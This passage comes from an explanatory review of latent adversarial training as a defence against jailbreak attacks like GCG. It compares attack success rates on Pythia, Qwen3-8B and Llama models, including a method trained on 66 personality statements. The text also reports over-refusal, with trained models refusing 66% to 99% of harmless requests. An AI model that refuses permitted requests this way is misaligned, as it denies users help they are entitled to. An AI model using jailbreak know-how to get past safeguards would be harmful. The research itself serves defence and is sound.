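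The correction's effectiveness depended heavily on where it was applied. On Pythia, the GCG attack succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token, and 26% when it covered the last 20 tokens. Later layers combine information from many tokens, so a disturbance in an uncorrected token can still reach the output. Corrections in very late layers also worked poorly, which is consistent with Casper and colleagues' preference for early layers in language models.

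### Training on 66 sentences

*Efficient Safety Alignment* comes closest to combining LAT with a small dataset. Its training set consists of 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", and contains no harmful requests. The model has to disagree with each statement while a targeted adversary pushes it towards agreement.

After 30 steps of personality training on Qwen3-8B, attack success was close to zero on direct requests and five other tests. Targeted latent adversarial training (LAT) on 4,947 harmful requests took 100 steps to reduce attack success on direct requests to about 5%. The personality-trained model refused 66% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, compared with 53% for the original model and 99% for the model trained with targeted LAT.

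Le and colleagues got more mixed results with an earlier version of the method, which used 45 desirable and 21 undesirable traits. On six collections of harmful requests, the share that Llama 3 handled wrongly fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. But the trained model also refused 97.3% of harmless test requests, only slightly fewer than the 99.6% refused with targeted LAT. On Llama 2, the success rate of GCG fell only from 40% to 34%.

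The 66 sentences probably strengthened existing tendencies rather than taught the models to be safe, because all of these models had already learned from much larger datasets to follow instructions and refuse some requests. In the Qwen experiments, training on unrelated traits or randomly assigned answers also eventually reduced attack success, but it severely damaged general ability. When Le and colleagues reversed the answers, Llama 3 became more vulnerable than the original model on most tests. Training on all 3,767 available statements preserved general ability less well than training on the chosen 66. The ablations in both papers vary the statements and answers but keep the adversary, so they do not show whether the same 66 sentences would work with random noise or with no perturbation at all.
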